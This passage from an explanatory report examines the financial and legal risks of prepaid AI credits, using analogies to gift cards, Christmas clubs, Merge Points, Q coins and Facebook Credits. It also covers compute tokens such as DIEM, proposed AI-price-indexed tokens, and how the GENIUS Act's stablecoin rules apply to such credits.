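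A developer who bought $50 of credits by card last month would therefore have a fair chance of a refund, but a company that paid a $500,000 invoice by bank transfer would not have this protection. Chargebacks can also hurt a struggling issuer, because the banks that process its card sales often hold back some of the money to cover future refunds, which reduces its float when it is short of cash.

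### Deposits and gift cards in US bankruptcy

Section 507(a)(7) of the US Bankruptcy Code ranks some prepaying customers ahead of general unsecured creditors. It covers individuals who paid a deposit for goods or services for personal, family or household use and never received them. In 2016 the priority covered up to $2,850 per person. The Code does not define "deposit", and judges at the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, where many large companies file, have disagreed about whether a gift card counts as one.

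In *In re WW Warehouse, Inc* (2004), a bankruptcy court decided that money paid for a gift certificate was a deposit entitled to priority, because people buy a gift certificate in order to buy something else later. Twelve years later, in *In re City Sports, Inc*, the same court reached the opposite conclusion. Massachusetts had claimed priority for holders of gift cards from City Sports, a failed sports retailer. The judge ruled that the purchase was complete as soon as the customer paid and received the card, so the money was no longer a deposit. He also warned that the ruling might make no practical difference, since City Sports was close to being unable to pay even the costs of its own bankruptcy.

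City Sports customers spent only about 16% of their outstanding gift card balances before the company's closing sales ended. About $1.4 million was outstanding when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2015. Its shops accepted the cards for 30 days after the court approved the sales, and about $1.18 million remained when the sales ended. Around $1 million of that was on cards more than a year old at the time of the filing, and many of their owners had probably forgotten them.

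A retailer that hopes to survive has more reason to keep accepting gift cards. Sports Authority had about $93 million in gift cards outstanding when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2016. It promised to honour them in its shops and online, citing the importance of customers' goodwill (Jackson, 2016, *Bankruptcy Court Is a Good Sport Allows Sports Authority Gift Card Redemptions*).

For AI credits, a ruling about flights may be more relevant than either gift-card case. Klayman and Felger's *What Constitutes a Consumer Deposit for Priority Treatment Under the Bankruptcy Code* describes a Delaware decision that prepayments to a flight company for future flights were deposits. A prepaid AI balance also pays for a service the company has yet to provide, and the customer cannot pass it on like a gift card. An individual subscriber with $50 of unused credits therefore has a reasonable argument for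 priority, but a business does not, because the priority covers only individuals buying for personal use.

Priority helps some creditors at the expense of others. If individuals held $10 million of the $100 million of credits in the example and had priority, they would be paid in full. That would leave $30 million for the other $1,990 million of claims, or 1.5 cents on the dollar instead of 2.

Britain has argued for decades about whether this is fair. The Cork Committee, whose 1982 report shaped modern British insolvency law, saw no essential difference between a customer who pays early and a supplier who waits for payment, since both give the company credit. It also thought that customers usually lost sums they could afford, whereas a failed retailer could ruin a small supplier. The Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer regulator, replied that customers are worse at judging whether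 a company will fail. With AI credits, the committee's point about credit applies to a business that buys $1 million of them to get a bonus, since it is lending to the provider and can ask to see its accounts. The regulator's point applies to someone topping up a chat subscription, who probably doesn't think of it as a loan.

### Farepak and Merge Points

Losses are worse when people use a scheme to save. Farepak was a British Christmas club whose members paid in during the year and received hampers or vouchers in December. When it collapsed in 2006, it owed £37 million to around 100,000 people, about £400 each according to the Law Commission's *Consumers facing large losses when retailers go bust should be protected*. Many members were poor and stood to lose most of a year's Christmas savings. The Commission thought compulsory protection for small losses would cost too much but saw a very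 strong case for regulating savings clubs. After the collapse, several other clubs had already agreed to hold members' money in trust.

Merge Plus, a South Korean company, promised an unlimited 20% discount to people who paid with its Merge Points. It had about a million users and 30 to 40 billion won of transactions a month, according to Asia Economy's *Mass Confusion Caused by Merge Point*. On August 11, 2021, after regulators warned that the points might fall under the law on prepaid payment services, the company suddenly stopped selling them and cut the number of places that accepted them. Hundreds of users went to its headquarters to demand refunds.

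During the panic, Asia Economy found people on the resale market offering 10,000 won for 200,000 won of points, or 5% of face value. A holder who had bought those points at the usual discount would have paid 160,000 won, and a normal refund of 90% of that price would have been 144,000 won. Some users suspected that the company itself was making the offers as a cheap way to settle its debts.

Some customers who had paid by card did better. Kim reports in *Merger Point Victims Can Also Receive Remaining Installment Payment Guidance* that regulators let 576 people who had bought points in instalments stop paying, which saved them up to 230 million won in total, or about 400,000 won each. Other customers had poor prospects. Asia Economy's *'Refund Crisis' Merge Point Incident Enters Collective Dispute Mediation* reports that by the time they entered collective mediation, the chief executive and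 the actual operator were in detention and on trial, and the business had almost stopped operating.

South Korean companies that sold prepaid units could once invest or spend customers' money as they liked. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports that a decree approved in September 2024 requires them to keep at least 100% of customers' balances separate from their own funds. Critics of the original bill had pointed out that it would not cover companies that never registered (Asia Economy, *Amendment to the Electronic Financial Transactions Act Alone*).

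Merge's users spent their points at other companies' shops and restaurants, so the points lost their use when those businesses stopped accepting them. OpenAI and Anthropic supply the service themselves, at a cost well below its price. A company that resells other firms' models is more like Merge, because it must pay a supplier whenever a customer spends a credit, and it can't do so if it has already spent the customer's money on something else.

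### Closing a scheme while solvent

A solvent company can close a scheme without its customers losing anything. On February 20, 2025, Amazon announced that it was ending Amazon Coins, its discounted unit for buying apps. It stopped selling Coins that day but let customers spend the ones they had until August 20 (Amazon 2025). City Sports gave its customers only 30 days. Amazon also promised to refund any Coins left at the end, according to FOX 29's *Amazon app store to shut down on Androids Aug. 20*. The Hans India's *Amazon to Shut Down Appstore on Android from August 20* adds that refunds would be automatic if the customer's payment details were up to date, so someone with an expired card might have had to request the refund.

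Amazon could afford to treat Coin holders generously because a Coin was worth only about a cent and many holders would keep buying other things from the company. An AI provider that replaced its credits with a new billing system would have the same reason to look after its customers. But OpenAI's terms let it terminate a balance, so its customers could not assume they would be treated as well as Amazon's were.

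A company that is shutting down altogether has no future sales to protect, but it may still refund its customers if it closes before its money runs out. Ollie, an AI assistant for families that had raised $7.5 million, announced that it would close on November 6, 2026 because it could not grow fast enough against larger rivals. *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ollie promised subscribers refunds for unused months.

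Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running, paid subscriptions remained active and billing had not changed. It said it would wind down the platform if no buyer offered to keep it running.

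Disney's bid covered only some of the assets. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court scheduled an auction for December 1 and a hearing for December 3 and 4, under a process that aims to sell the assets "free and clear" of earlier claims. A buyer on those terms does not take on what the old company owed its customers. It can choose which contracts to take over, and it may want the technology without the subscribers.

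Ollie and Character.AI sold subscriptions, which limits how much a customer can lose. A customer who pays monthly can lose about a month's fee, while one who buys a year's worth of credits in advance can lose nearly the full amount if the company fails soon afterwards.

### When everyone spends at once

Even a provider with plenty of cash may be unable to redeem its credits promptly. Unlike a banknote, which was backed by coin, an AI credit is a claim on machines that can process only so many model tokens per minute.

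Suppose customers hold $1.2 billion of a provider's credits and normally spend $100 million a month. The provider has capacity to serve $130 million a month. A rumour that the provider is in trouble then leads every customer to try to spend their whole balance in one month. The provider can serve only 10.8% of that demand. If it shares capacity in proportion to balances, a customer with $12,000 of credits gets $1,300 of service in the first month and needs more than eight further months to use the rest.

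The provider could free up capacity for customers by taking machines away from research. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers. If the same machines could do both jobs, moving all of them to customers would provide about five times the capacity customers normally use.

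| Monthly capacity | Share served in the first month | Time to serve all the credits |
|---|---|---|
| $130 million | 11% | 9.2 months |
| $500 million (all research machines moved) | 42% | 2.4 months |
| $1,200 million | 100% | 1 month |

Using up the research budget would also stop work on the next model, so a provider would probably limit customers' use long before that.

Another weakness of computing as backing is that it can't be stored. A bank that pays out no coin in January still has the coin in December, but machines that stand idle in January lose that month's work. If every customer in the example saved their credits until the last month before they expired, the provider could deliver only $130 million of service, and the other $1.07 billion in credits would expire. Customers are unlikely to act together on that scale, but a smaller version could easily happen with promotional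 credits, since those claimed in the same week expire in the same week.

A full run on AI credits is also less likely than a run on a bank. A depositor who withdraws coin has something of lasting value, but a customer who spends AI credits early needs useful work for the model to do, and most customers don't have eleven months of work waiting. Those who do, such as a company with a large archive to process, would have good reason to start at once if they thought the provider might fail.

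### Usage limits and suspended payment

A free bank that refused to pay coin to even one noteholder could expect the state to close it. An AI provider can limit how fast customers use their credits without breaking any promise, because it sets rate limits separately from the balance. Canada's 1890 law required a bank that suspended payment to pay interest on its notes, but the expiry date on an AI credit does not move while its holder waits, and the holder cannot sell the credit. If the customer in the example needed $4,000 of work that month and could get only $1,300, it would have to pay a rival $2,700 in cash while most of its credits sat unused.

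Usage limits are already part of normal service. Claude subscribers agree to five-hour and weekly limits when they sign up, whereas a bank that let depositors withdraw only a little each day would alarm them.

It is harder to tell when a shortage of machines is what stops customers from spending their credits. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, so most customers could not spend their credits on it. A provider may hold back a powerful new model because of security concerns, a lack of chips, or both. The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026) collected users' complaints from that day, including some about usage caps. The site exists to document AI's failings and chose the posts for that reason, and the complaints don't show why any company set its caps.

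Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that capacity was tight. It bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which cut into its third-quarter margin, much as a bank borrows coin at a high rate to avoid suspending payment. In both cases, customers get what they were promised and the issuer earns less. A provider with less cash might not be able to do this.

### How much is at risk

Anthropic is unlikely to fail within the life of a credit bought today. It has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within a year. Even with no revenue, it could pay those commitments and have about $62 billion left for staff and other costs.

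The company's finances look less secure over the longer term. Its total commitments of about $895 billion are roughly 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Kahn reports that it must pay much of its cloud bill even if customers use little, and that it expects its growth to slow. But these commitments run for years, while its credits last only one year. Unlike a cloud supplier with a ten-year contract, a customer who buys small amounts can recheck the company's finances before each purchase.

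Smaller issuers can fail much faster. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). At that rate, its revenue over the eight months was about $42 million, so it spent around $1.30 on computing for every dollar of revenue, not counting salaries.

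Even so, the sums are small for most customers. Someone who keeps an average of $100 in credits with a provider that has a 2% chance of failing in a year has an expected loss of $2. A start-up that accepts $2 million of OpenAI tokens and spends them evenly over a year holds $1 million on average, so the same 2% chance would mean an expected loss of $20,000.

The start-up could also lose more than its token balance. Because it paid in shares, it has no card payment to reverse. If the provider failed halfway through the year, the start-up would lose $1 million of tokens, but the provider would still own the right to the start-up's shares. Unless the agreement cancelled that right, whoever was winding up the provider could sell it to pay other creditors. If the start-up were worth $40 million at its next funding round, it would then have given up 5% of the company for half of the computing it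 had been promised.

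## When credits begin to circulate as currency

A start-up that doubted its provider's future would want to sell its credits, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid this. Credits can still be transferred, as the unauthorised trade in them shows, because a credit is a claim on work the provider has yet to do. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, describes resale as impossible because a model token is consumed as the model runs, but this reasoning applies to model tokens, not credits.

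### How a closed unit becomes money

The change happens in three steps: holders resell the unit, other businesses accept it, and people begin to quote prices in it.

Resale makes credits valuable to people who don't want the issuer's service. The customer who overbought by $800 could sell those credits at 10% off and recover $720, and the issuer would lose the breakage (revenue from credits that are never used). Speculators have little to gain while the issuer keeps selling new credits at face value, because nobody will pay more than that for second-hand ones. If the supply is limited, the resale price can climb far above face value. Resale also attracts thieves, who can buy credits with a stolen card and sell them for cash before the card's owner notices.

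A business that accepts the unit, such as a web designer who takes AI credits from a client, has to spend it with the issuer, sell it or pay someone else with it. Units therefore circulate for longer, and the issuer's float grows:

float = value of units sold each month × average months before redemption

If a provider sells $100 million of credits a month and customers spend them after an average of one month, $100 million is outstanding at any time. If each credit passes through three more holders before it is spent, and each keeps it for a month, $400 million is outstanding. At 5%, the interest the provider earns on that money rises from $5 million to $20 million a year. But the provider now owes four months of service, much of it to people who took the credits only because they expected to pass them on. If they lose confidence in the credits, they will all try to sell or spend them at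 once. Fraud also becomes harder to trace, unless the provider records every transfer.

When people quote prices in credits, the issuer's decisions affect contracts it has no part in. Suppose a designer agrees to build a website for 1,000 credits, and the provider then doubles the number of credits it charges for each task. Her fee now buys half as much computing, though the contract has not changed. Speculators have to guess both the issuer's next price change and how many people will keep using the credits. Free-banking notes never became independent units of account, because they were promises to pay dollars and shopkeepers set their prices in dollars.

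In *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies*, Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo (2026) propose a network of independent computer owners whose token would be close to a currency from the start. The token would be the only accepted payment for AI services on the network. Over any 90 days, owners would have to receive at least 75% of their pay in the token, and at least 75% of newly issued tokens would have to go to verified useful work. The researchers note that in most existing networks of this kind, the token's value is only weakly connected to demand for the service.

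### Tencent's Q coins

Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging service QQ, introduced Q coins in 2002 at one yuan each. Users bought them to pay for extras such as clothes for their online characters, ringtones and games. Few people in China had credit cards at the time, and Q coins were a convenient way to make small payments online.

By 2006 other game sites and some online merchants also accepted Tencent's Q coins. Tencent had not planned this and did not buy coins back, but merchants could sell them on auction sites, usually for a little less than a yuan each. Chinese media reported that people were using them to buy CDs and cosmetics and to gamble. Commentators asked whether the coin threatened the yuan.

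Q coins were never used on a large enough scale to displace the yuan. Officials estimated that trade in all virtual currencies in China came to several billion yuan in 2008, when about 3.4 trillion yuan of banknotes and coins was in circulation. Prices also stayed in yuan. Q coins offered a payment system outside the banks, with no reserve behind it and little check on who was paying whom.

In February 2007, 14 Chinese government departments, including the central bank, issued a notice on internet cafés and online games. It required the central bank to limit how much virtual currency a game company could issue and how much one person could buy. Holders could spend the currency only on the issuer's own virtual products. Refunds could not exceed what the holder had originally paid, and the notice banned trading the currency for profit.

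The culture and commerce ministries went further in June 2009. They banned using game currency to buy physical goods or any other company's services, and barred companies from both issuing a currency and running a market in it. An issuer that closed its service had to give 60 days' notice and refund unspent units in money or in another form that users accepted. Adults could still trade the currency through approved platforms that checked their identities. Tencent kept selling Q coins for its own services after the ban.

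### Facebook Credits

Facebook Credits reached other businesses by a different route. In January 2011 Facebook announced that from July 1 every game on its site would have to take payment through Credits. A Credit cost players 10 cents, of which Facebook paid the game's developer 7 cents and kept 3. Games could keep their own internal money, but players had to buy it with Credits.

Players could not sell Facebook Credits or give them to one another, so Credits never circulated freely. Only developers could turn them into dollars, at 70% of face value. West Virginia's saloon keepers paid a similar rate for scrip, although Facebook's 30% cut also covered card processing and access to its audience.

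In June 2011 Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the rules were anticompetitive. It objected to the fee, the exclusion of other payment companies, and a term that stopped developers from selling the same items more cheaply elsewhere. The last term affected prices most. Without it, a developer using a payment company that charged 5% could have sold the $5 seeds on its own site for about $3.70 and still earned $3.50. The Commission brought no case. Kickflip, a payment company that Facebook had shut out, sued in 2012, and a federal judge later let its antitrust claims go ahead.

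By then Facebook was already abandoning Credits. In June 2012 it said it would price items in local currencies, because most games had their own money and no longer needed another unit in between. Players had been converting dollars into Credits, then Credits into farm coins. Facebook converted the remaining balances into ordinary money and kept its 30% fee. Payments had brought in $557 million in 2011, about 15% of its revenue. That income came from Facebook's control over how players paid, and it did not need Credits to earn it. An AI provider that ran a marketplace for other companies' software could likewise take a large share of every sale without issuing a currency.

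### Universal basic compute

In 2024, Sam Altman told the All-In podcast that the future might look less like universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person, and more like "universal basic compute". TechSpot quotes him as imagining that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to somebody doing cancer research. He gave no further detail.

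In 2026 Sam Altman said he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had, and now favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", according to Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. He had funded a large three-year trial that paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 each month. On average they cut their working time by about 1.3 hours a week and spent more on healthcare, while an early improvement in well-being had faded by the second year.

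The argument for distributing compute is that if AI comes to do much of the economy's work, people who own some of the compute will share in the gains, whereas a fixed payment could fall behind. One objection is that nobody can pay rent with compute, but a recipient who has no use for it could sell it to a company that needs it.

The difficulty with selling an allotment of computing is that a fixed quantity loses cash value as technology improves. Suppose each person receives computing that costs $100 a month at list prices. If the provider then cut its prices by 80%, as OpenAI did for Luna in July, anyone could buy the same computing for $20, and no buyer would pay a recipient more. A fixed percentage of the provider's capacity would hold its value better if the provider kept adding machines.

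There might also be too few buyers. If 250 million adults each received $1,000 of compute a year, the total would be $250 billion, more than the $177 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates businesses spent on using AI in 2026. Recipients who wanted cash would compete with one another and with the provider to sell their credits. The scheme would also look more generous than it was. If computing costs the provider 15 cents per dollar of sales, each $1,000 grant would cost it about $150.

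Weeks objects mainly to who would be in charge. Voters can change a government payment, but people who depend on a company's compute are its customers. She prefers something like Norway's oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion, publishes its holdings and pays for public services under rules set by parliament. No company can take it away by changing its terms of service. She is arguing for higher taxes, and her comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose April 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund. But her point about control holds even if people can resell their compute at full price, because the issuer would still decide how much each slice contained and whether resale could continue. Shares in AI companies, the other form Altman mentioned, would pay dividends in money, which owners could spend anywhere.

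### DIEM in practice

Venice's DIEM token, which gives its holder $1 of credit a day when staked, is already a transferable claim on AI services. When Venice announced the token, its *Change Log* (2025) presented DIEM as the basis for a "compute marketplace" that users had long wanted.

Anyone can create a DIEM by locking up a quantity of VVV, Venice's other token. The quantity depends on how many DIEM already exist (S) and on a target (T):

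VVV locked per DIEM = 90 × e^(2 × (S ÷ T)³)

The target supply of DIEM was 38,000 at launch in August 2025. Venice's *What is the Mint Rate and where can I check it?* explains that the company would create the first 10,000 DIEM itself, which put the starting rate at about 93 VVV per DIEM. The rate is 665 VVV once the supply reaches the target. Destroying a DIEM releases the VVV behind it. The formula makes new DIEM so expensive near the target that the supply has stayed around 37,000, so DIEM's price has been free to move.

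CoinMarketCap's *Diem price* and CoinGecko's *DIEM Price* record DIEM's early high, low and later peak. Own Your Mind's *DIEM*, a detailed analysis of the token, gives two prices in between.

| Date | Price of one DIEM | One year's credit ($365) as a share of the price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2025 | $267 | 137% | CoinMarketCap |
| November 21, 2025 | $81 | 453% | CoinGecko |
| February 12, 2026 | $340 | 107% | Own Your Mind |
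| Late April 2026 | $1,082 | 34% | Own Your Mind |
| May 20, 2026 | $1,908 | 19% | CoinGecko |
| November 9, 2026 | $1,738 | 21% | FX Empire |

The price rose almost 24-fold in the six months to May, while the credit stayed at $1 a day. In euros, the price peaked at €2,312 on September 9 and had fallen 40% to €1,394 by a November snapshot from Coinbase.

In principle the price reveals what buyers think of Venice. For a buyer who uses all the credit and worries only that Venice will stop honouring it,

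price = yearly credit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance of failure)

At 5% interest, a price of $1,738 implies a 16% chance of failure a year. The same calculation for November 2025 implies that buyers expected Venice to last less than three months, which is hard to believe of a company still selling its service normally. The price was more likely low because few people knew about the token or had a use for it. The market is still thin, with only 23 trades in a day in Coinbase's snapshot, so the price is weak evidence about the issuer.

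The daily credit is fixed only in dollars, although Coinbase's listing says it "never changes value". Own Your Mind points out that Venice sets the prices of its models, so it can change how much work a dollar buys. Venice also sets the target DIEM supply. *Minting DIEM is about to get cheaper* (2026), from Own Your Mind, whose publisher holds VVV, reports that Venice began raising the target to 40,000 in four steps in August 2026, with no vote or compulsory delay. With 36,800 DIEM in existence, that change reduces the VVV needed to mint a new DIEM from about 554 to 427, or by 23%, and existing holders lose some of the scarcity they paid for.

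Staked claims may also have exceeded what Venice could serve. In April 2026 holders had staked 29,340 DIEM, but Venice's stated capacity was 18,148 a day. Venice had not explained how it would handle the excess, or whether the capacity figure meant something else. Credit expires every night, so holders cannot save it up for a run, but they could all use it on the same day.

People who create DIEM and sell them take the biggest risk. Someone who sold one for $340 in February would have had to pay $1,908 on May 20 to buy one back and release the VVV behind it. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes a strategy of selling the new DIEM, buying more VVV with the money, locking that up and repeating. This increases the gain if VVV rises and the loss if it falls.

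Holders who don't need AI can lease out their credit. DefiLlama, which tracks blockchain projects, lists a service that sells Venice computing for dollar stablecoins and passes 90% of the revenue to people who stake DIEM with it. Leasing exposes holders to extra risk. The terms of a similar scheme, AntSeed's *DIEM Provider Capacity Program*, guarantee neither revenue nor the token's value.

DIEM has hardly gone beyond resale. Venice lists its prices in dollars, and the people who lease out credit want to be paid in dollars. Even an employee paid in DIEM, the case closest to Osorio's fourth level, would find few shops that accept it.

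### A unit tied to the price of AI

A DIEM depends on one company's prices. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, propose a token that follows the prices of several AI providers and that software agents could use to pay one another. It would work as follows:

1. Independent computers collect the public prices of a set of models and take the median price for each model across the companies that sell it.
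2. They combine the medians into a weighted index, smooth it and limit how far it can move in one period.
3. The value of one ClawCoin is the current index divided by the starting index.
4. A buyer deposits dollar stablecoins and receives ClawCoin at that value. The holder can later return the coins for stablecoins at the value on that day.

Suppose a buyer puts $1,000 into ClawCoin. If the index rises 20%, the coins are worth $1,200 and still pay for the same amount of work. If it falls 41%, as the average price paid by Ramp's customers did between March and September 2026, the coins are worth $590 and still pay for the same work, but a buyer who had kept the dollars could have bought 69% more. ClawCoin protects its holder against price rises, which have been uncommon.

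Li and colleagues tested the design on a private network with artificial prices. Six kinds of agent, all running on the same model, carried out identical jobs under different payment systems. The agents completed 81.5% of jobs when they paid in a dollar stablecoin, 84.8% when each also kept its own private index of AI costs, and 92.7% with ClawCoin. Part of that gain probably came from payment controls rather than the index. The ClawCoin version also set the budget aside in advance and made either all of a job's payments or none, and a programmer could build the same controls for a dollar stablecoin.

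The design makes firmer provision for redemption than any AI credit on sale, but its reserve is in dollars while its debts rise with AI prices. If $1.1 million backs a million coins worth $1 each, a 10% rise in the index uses up the whole surplus. The contract therefore limits redemptions per period and puts the rest in a queue. In a simulated rush after a small price rise, it paid everyone within five periods. After two quick rises it paid 92%, and during a long rise it paid 61% and then paused. Li and colleagues count this as success because nobody took a forced loss and every claim in the queue remained valid, but a holder who needed the money that day would see it much as a noteholder saw a bank that had suspended payment.

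In a test for manipulation, one of five companies overstated its price by 50%, which moved an ordinary average by 11.8% and the median by 1.9%. The median offers no protection if most companies in the index raise their prices together.

### Trading the price without the service

Tokens from different models are poor substitutes for one another, which makes them hard to trade like oil or wheat. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that billing by the token nevertheless provides a basis for standard contracts. *TokenBank* (2026), by the company Nexilume Research, avoids the problem by using forwards that settle in cash. The buyer and seller agree on a price now, and later one pays the other the difference between that price and a published reference price. The buyer still purchases AI services in the ordinary way.

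payment to the buyer = amount covered × (later price − agreed price), with prices as multiples of today's

A company that covers $10,000 of spending at today's price receives $3,000 if prices rise 30%, and pays $3,000 if they fall 30%. Nexilume replayed 899,441 recorded requests under invented price paths and sampled 1,000 possible six-week periods for each. The table shows the effect of covering all of a company's forecast spending, with a 1.2% fee.

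| Assumed prices over the period | Change in average spending | Periods over budget, without and with the forward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +$26 | 62.2% → 63.3% |
| Rising steadily by 30% | −$305 | 72.1% → 61.4% |
| Falling steadily by 30% | +$358 | 54.1% → 65.5% |

The $26 is the fee, which implies that the forwards covered about $2,200. A steady 30% price rise raises the average price by 15%, which adds about $331 on that amount, and subtracting the fee leaves the $305. The saving follows from the assumed price path, and the seller of the forward pays for it. Covering the forecast did not make costs more predictable. In the rising case, spending varied slightly more with the forward than without it, because the company's actual use differed from the forecast. If the seller cannot pay, *TokenBank* records a default and does not pay in the seller's place.

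TokenBank can also transfer prepaid balances between customers. A transferred balance keeps its original expiry date and refund rights, so selling credits that are about to expire does not renew them.

### What transfer does to lock-in and runs

Transferable credits make it cheaper to leave a provider. The company that held $4,000 of credits lost $1,000 by spending them before it moved to a rival that charged 25% less. If it could sell the credits at 10% off, it would lose only $400 and could move at once. Selling makes sense whenever the discount on the credits is smaller than the rival's price advantage.

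That gap would not last if every customer could switch easily. Nobody would pay 90 cents for a dollar of credit when 75 cents bought the same work from the rival, so the credits would soon sell at 25% off. A higher price would mean many customers preferred the old provider or found it hard to leave. A legal market in OpenAI and Anthropic credits would therefore give a public, daily measure of how strongly customers were attached to each company, which a provider planning to raise prices might prefer to keep private.

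The same market would make a run more dangerous. In a run today, customers would be unlikely to redeem all their credits, because most have little extra work for a model. If holders could sell their credits, those with no use for them would sell to customers with large archives to process, and the provider would have to honor more credits at once. Some holders would get out by selling, but only at whatever price buyers offered, as holders of the Bank of East Tennessee's notes did in 1856.

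Regulators also watch a unit more closely once it circulates outside its issuer's own shop. China acted on Q coins after outside merchants began accepting them, although the sums were small. An AI provider could let customers sell leftover credits to other verified customers but forbid businesses to accept them as payment. Departing customers would recover most of their money, and few credits would end up with people who had no use for them. The provider would give up the income from unused credits and some of its bulk pricing, and it would have to keep credits from being used as payment, which Tencent failed to do with Q coins.

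## What stablecoin and prepaid-value rules require, and which credits they reach

After Q coins began circulating outside Tencent, China restricted them to buying Tencent's own products. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have made a similar distinction in advance. They impose heavy duties on the issuer of a private unit that people can turn into money or use to pay one another, and light duties or none if the unit buys only the issuer's own service. Japan is stricter and makes large issuers set money aside even for units that only they accept. Nearly all AI credits qualify for the lighter treatment under American and European rules, in part because of the providers' terms.

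### What counts as a payment stablecoin

The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) became law on July 18, 2025. It regulates "payment stablecoins", and a unit is one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a digital asset, which the Act defines as a digital representation of value on a cryptographically secured distributed ledger. In practice that means a blockchain.
- People use it to make payments or settle debts, or its issuer designed it for that.
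- The issuer has to convert, redeem or repurchase it for a fixed amount of money.
- The issuer claims, or leads people to expect, that it will keep a stable value against money.

"Money" here means a national currency or a bank deposit in one, so a promise of $1 of computing or of another token worth $1 does not qualify. The Act also excludes bank deposits and securities. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* summarizes the definition as a digital asset for payment or settlement that holders can redeem for a fixed amount, such as $1.

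A $10 balance at OpenAI is not a payment stablecoin under the Act, because it exists only in OpenAI's own records and OpenAI does not promise to redeem it for money. Compute tokens come closer to the definition. DIEM is on a blockchain and people trade it, but Venice never has to pay dollars for one. Holders could redeem ClawCoin, a proposed token that tracks AI prices, but they would receive stablecoins instead of money, and the amount would depend on an index instead of being fixed. The Act also told the Treasury to study tokens that promise a fixed price and rely solely on another token from the same issuer to maintain that price. DIEM relies on Venice's VVV token, but its price is not fixed.

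The condition about money makes the Act easy to avoid, because the Act puts duties only on companies that have promised cash. Suppose an AI company sold a transferable blockchain token that always bought $1 of its computing, and other businesses began accepting it. The token would seem to remain outside the Act, however widely it circulated, as long as the company never promised to pay money for it.

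### What the issuer of a stablecoin has to do

An issuer with $100 million of stablecoins in circulation must hold at least $100 million in reserve. The reserve can consist of cash, bank deposits withdrawable on demand, Treasury securities maturing within 93 days, and a few similar assets. The issuer may not pledge or reuse it except for narrow purposes, such as raising cash to meet redemptions. At a 5% yield, the reserve would earn $5 million a year. The issuer keeps that income but cannot spend the reserve itself on chips.

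The Act also bans issuers from paying holders any interest or yield, in cash, tokens or other consideration, solely for holding, using or keeping the coin. DIEM's daily dollar of credit looks much like a payment of this kind, and would be a problem for Venice if DIEM were a payment stablecoin.

A stablecoin issuer must publish a policy with clear procedures for timely redemption, and only a regulator can impose discretionary limits on redemption. The issuer must also disclose its fees for buying and redeeming the coin, and give at least seven days' notice before changing them. Every month it must publish the size and make-up of its reserve. An accounting firm examines the figures, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify them. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. OpenAI, by contrast, can change its credit terms without notice.

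The Act also changes who gets paid first when an issuer fails. The reserve does not belong to the bankruptcy estate, and coin holders have first claim on it. If it falls short, they also have first claim on the issuer's other assets, even ahead of the cost of running the bankruptcy. Suppose an issuer fails with $100 million of coins outstanding and only $90 million in reserve. Its other assets sell for $15 million, and the bankruptcy costs $8 million. Coin holders receive the full reserve and $10 million from the other assets, which leaves $5 million toward the cost of the bankruptcy.

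| | Coin holders | Lawyers and administrators |
|---|---|---|
| From the reserve | $90 million | nothing |
| From the other assets | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total received | $100 million | $5 million |
| Amount owed | $100 million | $8 million |

In the earlier example of a failed provider, holders of AI credits got 2 cents on the dollar. The more generous treatment of coin holders has a drawback, though, because lawyers who expect to be $3 million short may not want the job, and the holders need somebody to do it.

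Redemption stops when a stablecoin issuer files for bankruptcy, and holders then wait for a court order. The court must use its best efforts to start payments within 14 days of the required hearing. Carlson's history of banknotes shows why safe backing and easy redemption both matter. In February 2026, he noted that regulators had not yet written the rules for redeeming a failed issuer's coins. He added that only Treasury securities backed the national banknotes, whereas stablecoin issuers may hold bank deposits above the insured limit.

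### An AI company as a stablecoin issuer

An AI company that wanted to issue a true stablecoin would also have to set up a separate business to do it. A licensed issuer may do little except issue and redeem coins, manage the reserve and provide custody, so it could not sell access to a language model.

If the parent is a public company whose main business is not finance, it also needs the unanimous consent of a committee of the Treasury secretary, the chair of the Federal Reserve (or its vice chair for supervision) and the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). All three must find that the coin poses no material risk to the banking system, financial stability or the deposit insurance fund. The company must also agree not to use people's payment data to target advertising, sell it or share it outside the group without their consent. Google's parent, Alphabet, would need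 this vote, as would Anthropic once its planned share sale obliges it to file public-company reports. A private American company would need only the ordinary licence. A foreign company outside finance needs the committee's consent whether or not it is listed.

The Act also bans tying, so an issuer may not provide a service on condition that the customer buys another paid product from it or its subsidiaries, or agrees to avoid a competitor. A non-financial public company has to accept the same ban for itself and its affiliates. An AI company could not, for example, reserve its coin for paying subscribers. Company stores relied on a similar link between scrip and the shop, although a coin that anyone can redeem for dollars would give its holder much more freedom.

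The ban may not reach discounts. It covers conditions, so an AI company might still be able to charge 10% less to customers who paid in its affiliate's coin, which would steer people to the coin without requiring it. The Federal Reserve may write rules on tying and allow exceptions, so it could settle the question.

### The rules in December 2026

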